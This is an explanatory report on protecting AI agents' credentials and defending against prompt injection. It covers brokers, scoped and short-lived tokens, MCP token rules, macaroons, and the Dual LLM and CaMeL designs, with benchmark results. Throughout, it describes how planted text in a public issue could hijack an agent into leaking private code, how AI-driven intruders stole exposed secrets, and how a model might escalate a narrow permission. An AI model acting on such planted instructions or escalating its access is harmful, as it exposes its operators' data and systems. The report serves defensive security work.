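As a further protection, Google ties an agent's access tokens for Google Cloud to a certificate that it issues to that agent and replaces every 24 hours, according to *Managed Agent Platforms* (Levi, 2026), a review of vendors' public documentation. A copied token fails the check if someone uses it elsewhere, because it is no longer a bearer token, the kind that works for anyone who holds it. Levi found that OpenAI's documentation for its workspace agents covers in detail whose account an agent uses, but has comparatively little on the sandbox.

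### Can code in Anthropic's sandbox read the Git token?

Anthropic handles code repositories separately from MCP tools, and descriptions of how it does so conflict. According to the April post, Anthropic uses each repository's token to copy the code into the sandbox, then "wire[s] it into the local git remote". A remote is the address of the shared repository, which the version-control program Git keeps in a settings file next to the code. If a token is written into that address, any program that can open the file can read the token.

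The post adds that the agent never handles the token. That could mean the agent can't read it, or just that it doesn't normally need to. hi120ki's review describes the token as "embedded" in the remote, yet concludes that code in the sandbox cannot reach credentials. That conclusion would be wrong if the token were literally in the settings file. In July, Levi repeated Anthropic's wording.

The technical reference *Managed Agents* states that the GitHub token is never inside the container. When the agent pushes or pulls code, or calls GitHub's API for the attached repository, the request goes through a Git proxy on Anthropic's side. The proxy adds the token after the request has left the container, so code running inside can't read it.

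That reference is distributed in a third-party software package and appears to be a file from Anthropic's skill for developers. Anthropic's *Claude API skill* confirms that the company publishes such a skill and that it covers credential handling for hosted agents. The current product documentation, Anthropic's *Accessing GitHub*, is compatible with the description of the proxy but doesn't specify where the token is kept. It explains that the token is used to copy and push code and that a customer can replace it during a session.

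The sandbox therefore probably can't read the Git token, and "wired" probably means that the remote leads to the proxy. Anthropic uses a similar arrangement in the web version of Claude Code, where the sandbox holds a limited credential that a proxy exchanges for the user's real GitHub token. A customer can check by attaching a disposable token to a test repository and looking at the Git settings from inside a session.

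### Limiting what the broker will send

A broker that checks only the address would add the token to every request the agent sends to a code host, whether it was a search, a comment or a deletion. CapSeal, a prototype that Jin and colleagues published in April 2026, instead ties each use of a credential to a particular kind of request. The agent asks for permission to make that kind of request and receives a handle, a reference that works only in its current session.

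A request goes through six stages:

1. The agent registers a session with the broker, which runs on the same machine. The operating system tells the broker which process is calling, so one process can't pose as another.
2. The agent asks for a capability. It names the secret it wants to use, the type of action and the limits that should apply.
3. The broker checks this against the operator's policy. It can grant the capability, refuse it or require further approval.
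4. The agent sends the handle back with the details of a specific request.
5. The broker checks the request, adds the secret and carries out the action.
6. The broker produces evidence for an audit log, in which later tampering would be detectable.

Like Hardy's capabilities, the handle both identifies a resource and authorises its use. But the agent proposes the limits in stage 2, and a hijacked agent can propose loose ones. Much of the protection therefore depends on how strict the operator's policy is.

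For web requests, the limits cover the method (such as GET for reading or POST for submitting), the host and the path. The issue-sorting agent could have one handle for searching two private repositories and another for posting comments on the public one. The broker also limits the request's size and which headers it may contain, and refuses any authorization header the agent supplies. It checks the body against a schema, which describes the fields and types in a valid request. The broker adds the credential only to requests that pass every check, and removes credentials from the response.

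A schema for comments could require exactly one text field. That would block many malformed or unexpected requests, including some attempts to add extra instructions to the code host. It would not detect text copied from a private repository, because such a comment would still match the schema.

Handles would be less useful if an attacker could record a valid message to the broker and send it again. CapSeal requires each message to carry a rising sequence number, a random value that the agent may use only once, and a timestamp accurate to the millisecond. The broker rejects a message if it has seen the random value before or if the timestamp is too old. It also requires an active session, an unexpired handle and at least one call left in the allowance. An attacker therefore gains nothing by copying a message to another machine or repeating it later.

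### Why CapSeal runs SSH commands itself

SSH is a standard way to log in to another computer and run commands there. A user proves their identity with a private key, which a helper program called an SSH agent (unrelated to AI agents) can hold for them. Other programs connect to the helper through a socket, a local communication channel, and send it login requests to sign without ever receiving the key.

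Docker forwards this socket into its sandboxes. Processes there can't read or copy the private key, which satisfies the rule that the secret never enters the sandbox. But they can request the signatures needed to log in. An attacker who controls the AI agent can therefore log in to any server that accepts the key, as long as Docker's network rules allow the connection.

Jin and colleagues reject forwarding because they regard the socket as a powerful channel whose misuse is hard to limit, since the helper signs login requests without controlling what happens after the login. In CapSeal, the broker makes the connection and runs the command itself. Each capability names one server and one user, and the command must match an approved pattern with a limited number of arguments. In one recorded test, the limits were three arguments and 2,048 bytes of output.

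The broker also compares the server's cryptographic identity with the one recorded in the capability. If an attacker redirected the connection to a machine with the same name, that machine would not have the right key. The drawback is that existing tools that expect a forwarded socket need changes before they can work with CapSeal.

### What the CapSeal tests measured

Jin and colleagues compared CapSeal with two baseline systems that gave the agent its secrets directly. For both web requests and SSH, they ran a legitimate task, tried to make the agent disclose its secret, and tried to use the secret outside its permitted scope.

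| Outcome | Baselines, web | CapSeal, web | Baselines, SSH | CapSeal, SSH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret disclosed | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Secret used outside its scope | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Legitimate task completed | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

In the web tests, both baselines disclosed the API key every time and CapSeal never did. The tests used fixed prompts and scripts, so the baselines' disclosure rate of 1.000 shows that the key could leak, not how often a current model would reveal it. In the SSH tests, no system leaked anything, so those tests can't show an improvement.

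The misuse results don show whether CapSeal prevents unauthorised actions, because neither baseline allowed any. The confidence interval runs from 0 to 3.7%, as expected after about 100 trials with no failures. CapSeal's limits on paths, bodies and commands may well be valuable, but testing them requires a baseline that sometimes allows unauthorised actions.

CapSeal added little delay. It raised the median time for a web request from 0.160 to 0.309 milliseconds and for an SSH command from 7.470 to 7.678 milliseconds. Both increases were smaller than those of two other approaches, which Jin and colleagues rebuilt from public descriptions. Each figure comes from 500 trials against servers on the same machine, and the SSH times exclude the initial login. A language model usually takes seconds to produce its next tool call, so no user would notice the added delay.

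CapSeal's guarantees also exclude, as Jin and colleagues state, an attacker with full administrator rights on the machine, who could read the broker's memory or replace the program.

### Looking for the secret from inside

Kenney and colleagues tested a commercial broker, Corvic Security Vault, by running code where an attacker's code would run. Code in the sandbox receives the name of a connector, which is a stored record of an outside service's address and credentials. The code makes an ordinary request with no placeholder for the credential, and the vault adds the credential if the request goes to the connector's address.

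The researchers ran two experiments on 27 September 2026, one with a connector for GitHub and the other with a connector for FRED, the economic database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. They wrote down the expected result of every probe beforehand. Across the two experiments, they evaluated 16 probes in seven categories, and all gave the secure result.

A sandbox with no internet connection would pass most tests of this kind because nothing could leak from it, so the researchers included a positive control. Their code requested the logged-in GitHub user's details without supplying a credential. GitHub returned them, so the vault had evidently authenticated the request after it left the code's control.

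The vault added the credential to requests for the right destination, and the negative controls tested whether it would also send it elsewhere. Responses from three public echo services, which return whatever they receive, showed no sign of the credential. A request to OpenAI's API returned a missing-authentication error, even with the GitHub connector attached.

Further probes of the sandbox found nothing that looked like a secret in its 20 environment variables, and none of 12 common credential files existed. A request that the code had prepared for GitHub had no authorization header, so the vault must have added it later. Attempts to reach the metadata services of AWS and Google Cloud timed out after six seconds.

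FRED rejected the connector's request because the vault put the key in a header instead of the web address, where FRED requires it. Nothing leaked, and the researchers counted this as a functional failure rather than a security one. Operators will probably run into the same problem with other services, because a broker has to put each credential where the service requires it.

The researchers tested their own employer's product in their own account. They did not test whether a permitted server could redirect a request elsewhere, whether a token could be captured while the vault renewed it, or what would happen if an attacker controlled a permitted destination. Their search for secrets also relied on known formats, so it could have missed a secret in an unusual one. The positive and negative controls make the basic result fairly convincing for the cases they tried. They acknowledge that sixteen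 chosen probes are not enough to estimate how often the vault would fail in general.

The expert ratings by Kenney and colleagues, which go up to 25, cover eight threats before and after adding the vault.

| Threat | Without the vault | With the vault |
|---|---|---|
| Someone pastes a secret into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Indirect prompt injection | 25 | 12 |
| Credential sent to the wrong service | 20 | 4 |
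| Code finds a credential in the sandbox | 20 | 4 |
| Connection has too many permissions | 20 | 15 |
| Attacker reuses a long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
| Secret leaks through logs or errors | 16 | 8 |
| Misconfigured connection | 9 | 6 |

The experiments support some of these scores much better than others. The probes directly tested whether code could find the credential or send it to the wrong service, and the scores for those risks fall to 4. The score for pasted secrets falls just as far, but it assumes that people will use a connector instead, since no vault can stop a user from pasting a key into a chat. Kenney and colleagues also recommend detecting and blocking pasted keys.

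The score for prompt injection falls by about half, although the experiments did not include any injection attacks. Kenney and colleagues write that the most valuable next step would be to run an established prompt-injection benchmark on an agent with a vault, to measure the remaining risk instead of estimating it.

Excess permissions remain the highest-rated threat, because moving a token into a vault doesn't change what the token allows. hi120ki found the same limitation in Anthropic's product. If a company stores a Slack token that can read channels and post messages, it can't set the vault to allow only reading. It has to request a read-only token when it first connects the agent to Slack.

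## The case for giving each credential as little power as possible

A company can reduce what a credential permits instead of moving it. It can assume that somebody will eventually steal the credential or trick the agent into misusing it, and ensure that the attacker gains little. For the issue-sorting agent, that means removing every permission the job doesn't need and making the rest expire soon.

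Restricting what a credential can do limits the damage from mistakes as well as theft. If a token can't delete anything, no attacker, confused model or careless user can delete data with it. Operators can also use agents with restricted credentials more freely. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that can only read a database, which is suitable for far more uses than one that can write to a live system.

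### What a weak token contains

Suppose the company replaces the agent's token with one that has the fields below (the values are invented). An authorization server, the program that issues tokens, signs the fields so that any change to them makes the signature invalid.

| Field | Value | What it limits | Does it restrain a hijacked agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Read code in `export-engine` | Actions and resources | Yes |
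| Audience | `api.codehost.example` | Which service accepts the token | Only if the agent tries it elsewhere |
| Expiry | 15:00 today | How long the token works | Only until the harness renews it |
| Actor | `issue-sorter`, for the support team | Nothing by itself, but it shows who acted | No |
| Key | Fingerprint of a key outside the sandbox | Who can use the token | No |

A token's scope is the only field that limits a thief and a hijacked agent about equally. Most of the other fields hinder someone who has copied the token and wants to use it elsewhere or later.

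### Scope and audience

The code host checks each request against the token's scope before carrying it out. If the scope only allows reading one repository, the host rejects any request to change that repository or access another, regardless of why the agent made it. FlowHunt's *MCP Authentication and Authorization*, a software vendor's guide, recommends giving each token only the scopes that a single operation needs.

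Limiting an agent's credential to what a task requires is hard, because nobody knows at the start which operations the task will involve. MCP addresses this with step-up authorisation, in which the agent's software begins with a few scopes and requests more when a server refuses a call. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts MCP, the July 2026 revision clarifies that the software should keep the scopes it requested earlier when it asks for new ones. This prevents a long task from losing access halfway through, but permissions can pile up, so the token may be most powerful late in the task, when the context contains the most untrusted text.

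The audience field names the service that should accept the token. Archestra's *Audience-bound tokens, in one example* describes an attack that checking this field prevents. Two servers trust the same authorization server. An attacker finds a token for the first server, perhaps in a log or an error message, and sends it to the second. The second server finds that the signature, issuer and expiry time are all valid, so it lets the attacker in unless it also checks the audience.

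### Why an MCP server must not pass on its client's token

In MCP, a client requests access on someone's behalf, an authorization server issues tokens, and a server accepts those tokens and provides tools (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The client is part of the agent's software. If the company's code search were an MCP server, it would receive a token from the client and then have to call the code host's API. The easiest way to write such a server is to have it forward the same token to that API.

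The Model Context Protocol's current *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires a server to reject any token not issued for it. If the server calls another service, it must use a separate token from that service's authorization server and "MUST NOT pass through the token it received from the MCP client". The client must also name the intended server whenever it requests a token.

The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* gives several reasons to limit each token to one service. A token that works at both an MCP server and a code host lets its holder call the code host directly, bypassing the MCP server's rate limits, request checks and monitoring. Logs also become less useful, because the code host may attribute requests to the wrong sender and the MCP server may be unable to tell its clients apart. A server that forwards tokens without checking them can also help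 someone with a stolen token extract data. And if several services accept the same token, an attacker who breaks into one can use it at the others.

The first reason matters most for the issue-sorting agent. A search tool may only allow searches, but that limit no longer holds if the token in its log also works at the code host.

Developers don't always follow the rule. Nextcloud MCP Server's *ADR-005*, a design record for software that connects agents to the Nextcloud file-sharing system, acknowledged that the server's default mode violated it. In that mode, the server checked that incoming tokens were meant for it but then forwarded them to Nextcloud. The project's alternative mode exchanges the token for a new one. WorkOS, which sells login software, reports that many MCP servers still don't check whether tokens were meant for them. Authorisation is optional in MCP.

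### Exchanging a broad token for a narrow one

Token exchange gives the search server a proper way to obtain its second token. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), an internet standard from 2020, defines the messages. An exchange for the issue-sorting agent could work like this:

1. The MCP server receives a token that names it as the audience.
2. It sends that token to the authorization server and asks for one that the code host will accept, with permission to read `export-engine`. It can include a second token that proves its own identity.
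3. The authorization server decides whether this client may have those permissions for this user.
4. If so, it issues a new token with the new audience, a scope and an expiry time.
5. The MCP server uses the new token at the code host and never sends it to the agent.

The new token can identify both the person the request is made for and the program acting for them, which the standard calls delegation. The standard also permits impersonation, in which the token identifies only the person, so the code host can't tell that a program was involved. If one program delegates to another, the token can list the whole chain, but the earlier programs are included only as a record, and a service considers only the person and the current program when deciding whether to allow a request.

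The standard leaves the new token's permissions to the authorization server's policy, so a careless policy could allow a narrow token to be exchanged for a broad one. The program that requests the exchange must also be inaccessible to the agent. Otherwise, an attacker who hijacks the agent can request any token the policy allows.

### Short lives and refresh tokens

A service usually accepts an access token until it expires, even if the user has since logged out or changed their password. In FlowHunt's comparison, a thief who steals a token at the start of a session can use it for 24 hours if it has a 24-hour lifetime, but for at most five minutes if it has a five-minute lifetime. The Model Context Protocol text recommends short-lived tokens but doesn't require them.

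A task that takes all day still needs a working token. OAuth's usual solution is a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that a program exchanges for new access tokens. If the refresh token sits in the same folder as the access token, an attacker can steal both, and the access token's short expiry time does little to limit the damage.

For programs that can't keep a secret, such as an app on a user's computer, MCP requires the authorization server to replace the refresh token each time the program uses it. If a thief and the owner both hold a copy, one of them will eventually present a token that has already been replaced, which reveals the theft and lets the server cancel the whole series. The thief may already have done damage by then.

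### Tying a token to a key

*OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession* (RFC 9449), a 2023 standard known as DPoP, lets a service demand a cryptographic key along with the token:

1. The client creates a pair of keys, one public and one private.
2. When it requests a token, it signs the request with the private key. The authorization server puts a fingerprint of the public key in the token.
3. For each later request, the client signs a short proof containing the request's method and address, the time, a one-time identifier and a hash of the token.
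4. The service checks that the proof fits the request and that its key matches the fingerprint.

Someone who finds the token in a log can't produce the proof without the private key. But if the key is in the sandbox too, an attacker who can read the token there can probably also read the key. A broker could hold the key and sign for the agent, but a hijacked agent would still get its requests signed, much as it would through Docker's forwarded SSH socket. The proof also doesn't cover the body of the request, so a comment full of private code would pass the check.

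An attacker who controls the client for a few minutes can also sign proofs dated in the future and save them for later. A service can prevent this by requiring each proof to include a random value that the service has just sent to the client.

### Macaroons: credentials that the holder can weaken

With token exchange, a program has to ask the authorization server each time it wants a weaker token. In 2014, Birgisson, Politz and colleagues at Google proposed the macaroon, a credential that its holder can weaken without asking the server. Its restrictions, called caveats, are conditions that a service checks before it accepts a request.

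A macaroon relies on HMAC, a function that combines a key and a message into a short code. Anyone with the key and the message can calculate the code, but nobody can feasibly work backwards from the code to the key. The code host starts with a secret key K and an identifier, and each added caveat uses the previous code as its key:

s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "repository = export-engine")

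s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "action = read")

s₃ = HMAC(s₂, "time before 15:00")

Suppose the company's harness has the original macaroon, with the code s₀. It adds the three caveats and gives the agent the identifier, the caveats and s₃. When the agent makes a request, the code host recalculates the chain from K. If the result is s₃, nobody has changed the caveats, and the host then checks that the request satisfies each one.

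The agent can add a fourth caveat by using s₃ as the next key. It can't remove the time limit, because a valid macaroon without that limit would need s₂, which the agent never received. A caveat can also require evidence from another service, such as proof that a particular employee is logged in.

This would suit the issue-sorting agent quite well. The harness could make a new, restricted macaroon for each issue before the model reads it, with no extra network request. But the harness would have to keep the original macaroon away from the agent, and the code host would have to support macaroons and be able to check the caveats. A macaroon is still a bearer token, so anyone who steals it can use it within its limits.

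### Counting what one theft exposes

In this example, whose numbers are also invented, the company's current token lasts 90 days and can read and write to 40 private repositories. A replacement with these limits lasts one hour and can read only one repository.

| What a thief gets | 90-day token | One-hour token |
|---|---|---|
| Repositories to read | 40 | 1 |
| Repositories to change | 40 | 0 |
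| Longest possible use | 2,160 hours | 1 hour |
| Average time left, if the theft happens at a random moment | 45 days | 30 minutes |

The old token gives 40 repositories × 2 permissions (read and write) × 2,160 hours = 172,800 repository-hours of access, while the new token gives one. That ratio greatly overstates the value of a short lifetime. If a thief can copy a repository in 30 seconds, copying all 40 takes 20 minutes, so a one-hour token for all 40 would expose nearly as much existing code as the 90-day token does. Most of the reduction in exposure of existing code therefore comes from the narrower scope.

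A token's lifetime matters more for code that the company hasn't written yet, because the thief could keep collecting it for up to 90 days. A short lifetime does less to contain a token with write access, because an attacker needs only a moment to add a hidden flaw to a program, and the flaw stays after the token expires.

The agent would need a second token to post public comments. An attacker who hijacked the agent could still use the two tokens together to leak private code, but only from one repository instead of 40.

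It also matters who chooses the repository. If the agent requests a token for whichever repository the issue seems to concern, a stranger can influence the choice by describing a different bug. Forty successful attacks might then expose all 40 repositories, for an hour each. A fixed list of the repositories that support work needs would limit how many could be exposed.

### Five minutes from search to theft

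Attackers can do a lot before a token expires. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers whose AI agents searched GitHub for the secrets of OAuth applications, then used those secrets to act inside the victims' cloud accounts. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* gives the timeline of one intrusion. Five minutes after the search began, an agent had found an application's secret in public code, signed in as that application and started taking data from Azure Key Vault, Microsoft's store for secrets. Some of its requests failed because they used the wrong API version, but about 28 seconds later it succeeded with the right one.

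Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) notes that this was a single observed case, not an average. Reports differ on the software involved. Help Net Security attributes the intrusion to ARTEX, an open-source tool that uses AI agents to test networks for weaknesses, while Cybersecurity360's *Artex* says that Microsoft attributed it only to agentic software in general.

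Other attacks have taken longer. Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) cites a case from Google in which attackers went from one compromised account to deep system access in 15 minutes. A Chinese state-aligned group went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026).

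We can use these times to estimate roughly how much short lifetimes help. If a thief steals a token at a random moment in its lifetime L and needs time d to do damage, the chance that the token lasts long enough is 1 − d/L, or zero if d is longer than L.

| Token lifetime | Thief needs 5 minutes | Thief needs 15 minutes | Thief needs 3 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 15 minutes | 67% | 0% | 0% |
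| 1 hour | 92% | 75% | 0% |
| 24 hours | 99.7% | 99.0% | 87.5% |
| 90 days | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 99.9% |

A one-hour token stolen at a random moment would usually outlast the fastest of these attacks. The real odds are probably worse for the company, because the harness issues a new token when the agent picks up an issue, so an attack planted in the issue's text starts with almost the whole hour left. Microsoft's intruder also needed less than five minutes after finding the secret, since the search took up some of that time.

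Short-lived access tokens would not have helped in the Microsoft case, because the leaked secret was the password the application used to obtain them. The intruder could have signed in again whenever a token expired. The risk depended on how long the password itself remained valid after somebody put it in public code.

Short credential lifetimes work very well against leaks of old secrets in code and logs, but poorly against an attacker who already controls the agent. GitGuardian, which sells software for finding leaked secrets, retested credentials that had been valid in 2022 and found that more than 64% still worked in January 2026. If those credentials had expired within an hour, nearly all would have been useless before anyone searched for them.

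Microsoft recommends using managed identities where possible, according to Infobae. These let a program prove its identity to a cloud service without a stored secret that a developer could publish by mistake. For programs that can't switch, it recommends replacing secrets regularly, limiting how long they last and granting only the permissions the job requires.

Those permissions determine what an attacker can do in five minutes. In an intrusion that Microsoft (2026) attributes to a group called Storm-2949, the attacker tried to add new credentials to an application's identity to keep access after losing the stolen user accounts. The attempt failed because the attacker lacked the necessary permissions. But one of the stolen accounts had the Owner role over a vault. Specops Software, a password-security company, reports that the attacker changed the vault's access settings, took dozens of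 secrets in four minutes, and used them to get into the application that was its original target. An assessment of what a credential exposes should therefore include every other credential it can reach.

### Whose permissions should an agent have?

An agent can act with its user's permissions or under its own identity. If it acts as the user, the services it calls apply that person's existing access limits, so a junior employee can't use it to read the directors' files. But the agent can also do everything else the user can, and the logs may not show which of them took an action.

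An agent with its own identity can have fewer permissions than any employee. Its actions appear under its own name, and the company can cut off its access without locking anyone out. But because many people share the agent, an employee who can't open a repository may be able to get its contents through the agent if the agent has access. This would make the agent a confused deputy even without a malicious outsider.

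The choice is harder for the issue-sorting agent because it isn't obvious who its user is. It could act for the engineer who installed it, with an engineer's access to private code, or for the stranger who filed the issue, with access only to what is public. Limiting the agent to the stranger's access would prevent the theft of private code, but it would also prevent the agent from finding most bugs.

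A delegated token can identify both the person and the agent, so a service could allow only what both may do. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, keeps the user's credentials in the computer's password store. The agent's virtual machine receives a token with reduced permissions for one session, and this token can be revoked without affecting the user's own credentials. Anthropic expects that the right approach for agents in general may be a blend of giving them their own identities and letting them inherit their users' permissions.

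The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on the same problem. In its concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), NIST asks whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for one task, whether to tie it to particular hardware or software, and how to issue, update and revoke the agent's keys. In its February announcement, NIST (2026) also asked about controls against prompt injection and invited comments until 2 April.

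*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, an Identiverse conference listing, reports more than 600 formal responses and mentions a planned demonstration project. NIST's page for the project, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, offers a summary of the comments, and NIST now accepts feedback on a rolling basis. A company that needs to decide today can consult NIST's questions and other people's answers, but NIST has no finished standard for agent identity.

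### Can anyone predict what a model will do with a weak token?

Anthropic chose not to rely on narrow token scopes for its hosted agents because such scopes encode "an assumption about what Claude can't do with a limited token".

If the code host enforces a token's scope correctly, a read-only token can never write, however capable the model using it. But choosing a scope also involves an assumption about what the permitted actions could lead to. Suppose a token can change only one harmless-looking repository, but the company's build system automatically runs whatever is in that repository and has its own passwords. A model that understands the build system could use the small permission to get larger ones. The person who chose the scope may never have thought of that route, and a better model is more likely to find it.

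This is a good argument against relying on scopes alone, but a weaker one for leaving them broad. A broker that checks only the destination would still let a hijacked agent use the company's old token on all 40 repositories, and a model clever enough to do unexpected damage with one repository could presumably do more with 40. Anthropic uses reduced tokens for Cowork, which suggests that it doesn't see the two measures as alternatives either.

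## The case for deciding outside the model which actions are allowed

Even with a broker and narrowly scoped tokens, a stranger could file an issue that gets the issue-sorting agent to copy code from `export-engine` into a public comment.

People who favour authorising actions outside the model argue that a model should not decide what happens next once it has read untrusted text, because such text must never determine an action or its target. They want ordinary code or a person to check what the model proposes before the executor carries it out.

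### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, gives developers a simple test for spotting the danger in advance. Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", warns that an attacker can easily steal data through an agent that combines:

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content;
- a way to communicate with the outside world that could carry the data out.

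The issue-sorting agent has all three. So did GitHub's official MCP server in 2025, which could read public issues, read private repositories and create pull requests.

A developer can apply this test just by listing an agent's tools. Removing any one of the three capabilities prevents this kind of theft. If the company's agent lost access to private code, it could sort issues but seldom diagnose them. If it stopped reading strangers' issues, it would have little left to do. If it sent its replies to an engineer instead of posting them, the company would keep most of the benefit, but handling the replies would take some of the engineer's time.

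Willison also thinks the outgoing channel is the easiest to cut. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which began reaching ordinary ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, limits outbound requests that could carry data to an attacker, but planted text can still reach the model and distort its answers. Outgoing channels are easy to overlook, because an image that loads automatically or a link the user clicks can carry data in its web address.

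The trifecta is a test for data theft, and an agent can do other harm without all three parts. For example, an agent that reads strangers' text and can delete records may delete the wrong ones, even if it can't access private data. The test also applies to a whole set of tools, so it can't distinguish a harmless comment from one that leaks private data. A company that wants to keep all three parts needs a way to judge individual actions.

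### Two models and a controller

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing the agent's work between two models. A privileged model takes instructions from trusted sources and can call tools. A quarantined model reads untrusted content and has no tools. An ordinary program called the controller sits between them. It stores untrusted text and shows the privileged model only a name for it, such as `$VAR1`.

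In the company's case, the privileged model would instruct the controller to fetch the new issue and store it as `$VAR1`. It would then instruct the controller to have the quarantined model summarize `$VAR1`, store the summary as `$VAR2`, and finally send `$VAR2` to an engineer. The privileged model never reads the issue or the summary, so it can't follow any instructions in them.

The one exception is when the quarantined model has to pick from a fixed set of categories. The controller can then verify that the answer is one of them and pass it on, so the agent could handle a crash report differently from a billing question.

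Willison called this solution "pretty bad" because it is complicated to build and a single mistake could expose the privileged model to untrusted text. Two years later, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out another flaw. An attacker can't add a tool call, but can still change the values that the planned calls use. In their example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to find the address. If an attacker has tampered with the notes, that model may return the attacker's address, and the assistant will send the document there.

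*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a similar failure closer to the company's problem. Planted text makes the quarantined model quote private notes in a reply, and the agent sends the reply because its plan already included sending one.

### How CaMeL follows each value

Debenedetti and colleagues designed CaMeL to fix this flaw. It keeps the two models but also tracks where each piece of data came from. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, called it the first mitigation he had seen that claimed strong guarantees. For the issue-sorting agent, whose standing instructions take the place of a user's request, it would work like this:

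1. The privileged model reads the standing instructions and the tool descriptions and writes a short program. It has not seen the issue.
2. A special interpreter, which accepts only a restricted form of the Python language, runs the program.
3. When the program needs to make sense of outside text, the interpreter passes the text to the quarantined model, which returns a value and can't call tools.
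4. The interpreter labels every value with its origin and the people who may read it. A value that depends on other values inherits their restrictions.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the labels on the arguments with the company's policy. It can then allow the call, block it or ask a person.

The program might be:

```python
issue = read_issue(312)
phrase = ask_quarantined("Which feature is failing?", issue)
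matches = search_code("export-engine", phrase)
reply = ask_quarantined("Explain the likely cause.", issue, matches)
post_comment(312, reply)
```

By the last line, the interpreter has these labels:

| Value | Origin | Could a stranger have influenced it? | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| `issue` | The public issue | Yes | Anyone |
| `phrase` | `issue` | Yes | Anyone |
| `matches` | Private code, searched for `phrase` | Yes, by affecting which lines match | Company staff |
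| `reply` | `issue` and `matches` | Yes | Company staff |

Suppose the issue contains a planted request to quote the matching code in full, and the quarantined model obeys. The company's policy allows a comment only if everyone who can read the destination is allowed to read the text. Anyone can read issue 312, but only staff may read `reply`, so the interpreter blocks the comment. This check doesn't depend on the wording, so the attacker gains nothing by asking for a paraphrase or a translation.

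The same policy would block a legitimate reply. In the example in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, the reply always counts as private because it depends on the notes, so the check stops it whether or not there is an attack. The company now knows that the job it gave the agent always involves publishing something derived from private code, and it has to decide how much of that it is willing to publish.

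It could have the agent post an acknowledgement based only on the issue and send the diagnosis to an engineer. Or it could let the quarantined model choose one of four fixed replies, such as "known bug" or "fixed in the next release", and make an exception to the policy for that choice. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) says that a related system called FIDES offers such an exception for values with few possibilities.

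A choice among four replies can reveal at most 2 bits (log₂ 4), so an attacker would need at least 64 replies to extract a 128-bit key from the private code, and the company might notice before then. Garby and colleagues object that nobody can tell from a single run whether an exception let through a harmless value or a leak.

### What CaMeL blocks and what it costs

Most tests of CaMeL use AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and a set of planted attacks. Garby and colleagues report that two attacks succeeded in CaMeL's original evaluation. In one, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, which the benchmark counted as a successful attack. In the other, the user had asked the agent to make a payment using the instructions in a document, and the document was false.

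Later tests also found strong security, but CaMeL failed many ordinary tasks. In *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL had the lowest attack success rate of the systems compared, with none of 629 attacks succeeding, but it completed only 29 of the 97 tasks. The SecureClaw system, which keeps the usual loop of tool calls instead of a fixed plan, completed 59.

Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks with its policy checks on and off, and compared it with Randori, an agent they built. They ran each task three times.

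| Agent | Model | Ordinary tasks completed (of 48) | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, checks off | GPT-5.2 | 32 | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, checks off | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, checks on | GPT-5.2 | 18 | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL, checks on | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 | 0 of 357 |
| Randori, checks on | GPT-5.2 | 36 | 2 of 432 |
| Randori, checks on | MiMo-v2.5 | 31 | 0 of 432 |

CaMeL fixes its plan in advance even with its policy checks off, so the drop from 32 or 34 tasks to 18 comes from those checks. The size of that drop is uncertain because there are so few distinct tasks. Even on GPT-5.2, where Randori completed twice as many tasks as CaMeL with checks, their 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly.

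The security results come more from the fixed plan than from the labels. The benchmark pairs each banking task with nine attacks, for 144 pairs. In 97 of them, the attack requires an action that a sensible plan for the task would never contain, so the labels are rarely needed. The other 47 pairs are the main test of the labels.

One task showed how a plan can remove this protection. The user asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, so the privileged model wrote a program that could call any of the tools, depending on the file's contents. With the checks off, an attacker only had to change the file to control which tool the program called.

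Two features help Randori complete tasks despite the checks. It first runs its program on artificial data, where it can safely correct mistakes before touching the real account. It can also mark a particular untrusted value as acceptable for a sensitive action, which Garby and colleagues call endorsement. It sets endorsements before reading any outside data, so planted text can't add one. Without endorsement, the number of tasks completed with MiMo-v2.5 fell from 31 to 26.

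### Where labels go missing

A label protects a value only if the interpreter never loses the label. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL could lose a label when a program left a variable unchanged. Suppose a program changes a public variable only if a customer's balance is low. CaMeL updates the variable's label only when the program changes the variable. Otherwise the variable still counts as public, although its unchanged value reveals that the balance is not low.

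The loop that reruns a failed program was outside the interpreter and created another leak. Whether a policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so repeated attempts could reveal the secret one bit at a time.

Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language, LLMbda, to close such gaps. They proved in Lean, a proof checker, that in any program without endorsements, changing the secret inputs doesn't change the probabilities of what an outsider sees, except by affecting whether the program finishes. The proof applies to the interpreter that actually calls the model, but it assumes developers have labelled the data sources correctly and put checks on every sensitive tool.

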